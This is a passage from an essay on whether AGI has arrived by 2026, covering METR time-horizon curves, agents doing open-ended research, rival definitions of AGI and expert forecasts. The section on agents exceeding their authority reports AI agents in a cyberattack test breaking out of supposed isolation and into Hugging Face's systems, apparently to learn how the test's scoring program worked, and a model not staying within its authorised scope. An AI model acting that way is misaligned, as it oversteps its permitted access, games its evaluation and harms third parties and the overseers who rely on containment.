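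Few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time, and a model's time horizon can be much shorter when higher reliability is required. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on GPT-6, reports a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures probably describe Claude Opus 4.6 rather than GPT-6, since they match METR's result for that model.

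We can estimate what they would imply for higher standards. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and P is 0.8 at 70 minutes, k is about 0.59. The same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The 99% figure is far outside the range METR has measured and shouldn't be taken literally, but the curve does show why a model can finish some jobs that take a person a whole day and still need supervision on much shorter ones.

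People also fail at long tasks, but they often notice that something is wrong and ask for help. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months.

### Research without a fixed question

Some tasks are difficult because nobody has specified what a good answer would look like. Kirgis and colleagues studied such tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

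Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and human researchers also have many papers rejected. But for the Riemann hypothesis, Riemann had already supplied the statement to prove, and Lean could check each step, so a model could try many approaches and discard those that failed. An open-ended project has no such check, so someone has to decide which result is worth having and whether the evidence for it is good enough. This is close to what Dreyfus meant by telling the essential from the accidental.

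### Agents that exceed their authority

A capable agent may also act without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyberattack skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

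The attack hardly counts against the agents if AGI is defined only by abilities, since breaking into a company's systems takes considerable skill. But doing a job as well as a person also requires knowing what the job doesn't include. An accountant who burgled the tax office to find out how it selects returns for inspection would not be a good accountant, even if her figures were accurate. Engineers therefore have to get agents to stay within the limits of a job before handing over much of the work they can otherwise do.

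### Whether AGI has arrived

The term "artificial general intelligence" used to be less contentious. According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 to little notice. Legg suggested it again a few years later as a title for a book about machines with general abilities rather than programs for a single task. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has drifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

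In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that human-level intelligence had already arrived. They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection or skill at everything, since no person has either. At the launch of Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

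ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, even though Astra had almost completed its test. The organisers said that the puzzles are closed and deterministic (the same action always has the same effect), and so lack the complexity of the real world. Marcus, who helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, also disputed that Astra is AGI. LeCun holds that language models aren't a viable path to human-level intelligence. His comparisons with teenagers, children and cats suggest that he wants a machine to learn quickly in the physical world.

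Huxiu identifies four standards in use, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed on each of them:

| Standard | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value (OpenAI) | Astra can work for days on jobs that combine several occupations | The shop in San Francisco; a great deal of paid work is physical |
| Efficient learning (François Chollet, who created the ARC tests) | Astra needed fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 | It invented useful notation for a puzzle but couldn't carry it over to the next |
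| A broad profile of mental abilities (Google DeepMind) | Very high scores in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles | Success falls quickly as tasks get longer |
| Faster scientific research (Anthropic) | Agents did all the engineering for two research projects | The original authors rejected both results |

Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a machine that had clearly crossed the threshold would end the argument. This would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind. Someone whose standard for AGI is a robot with a child's dexterity and someone whose standard is a good research assistant could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

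Experts' forecasts also vary partly because they use different definitions of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard most people couldn't meet in even one. In July, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a more demanding "general AI system".
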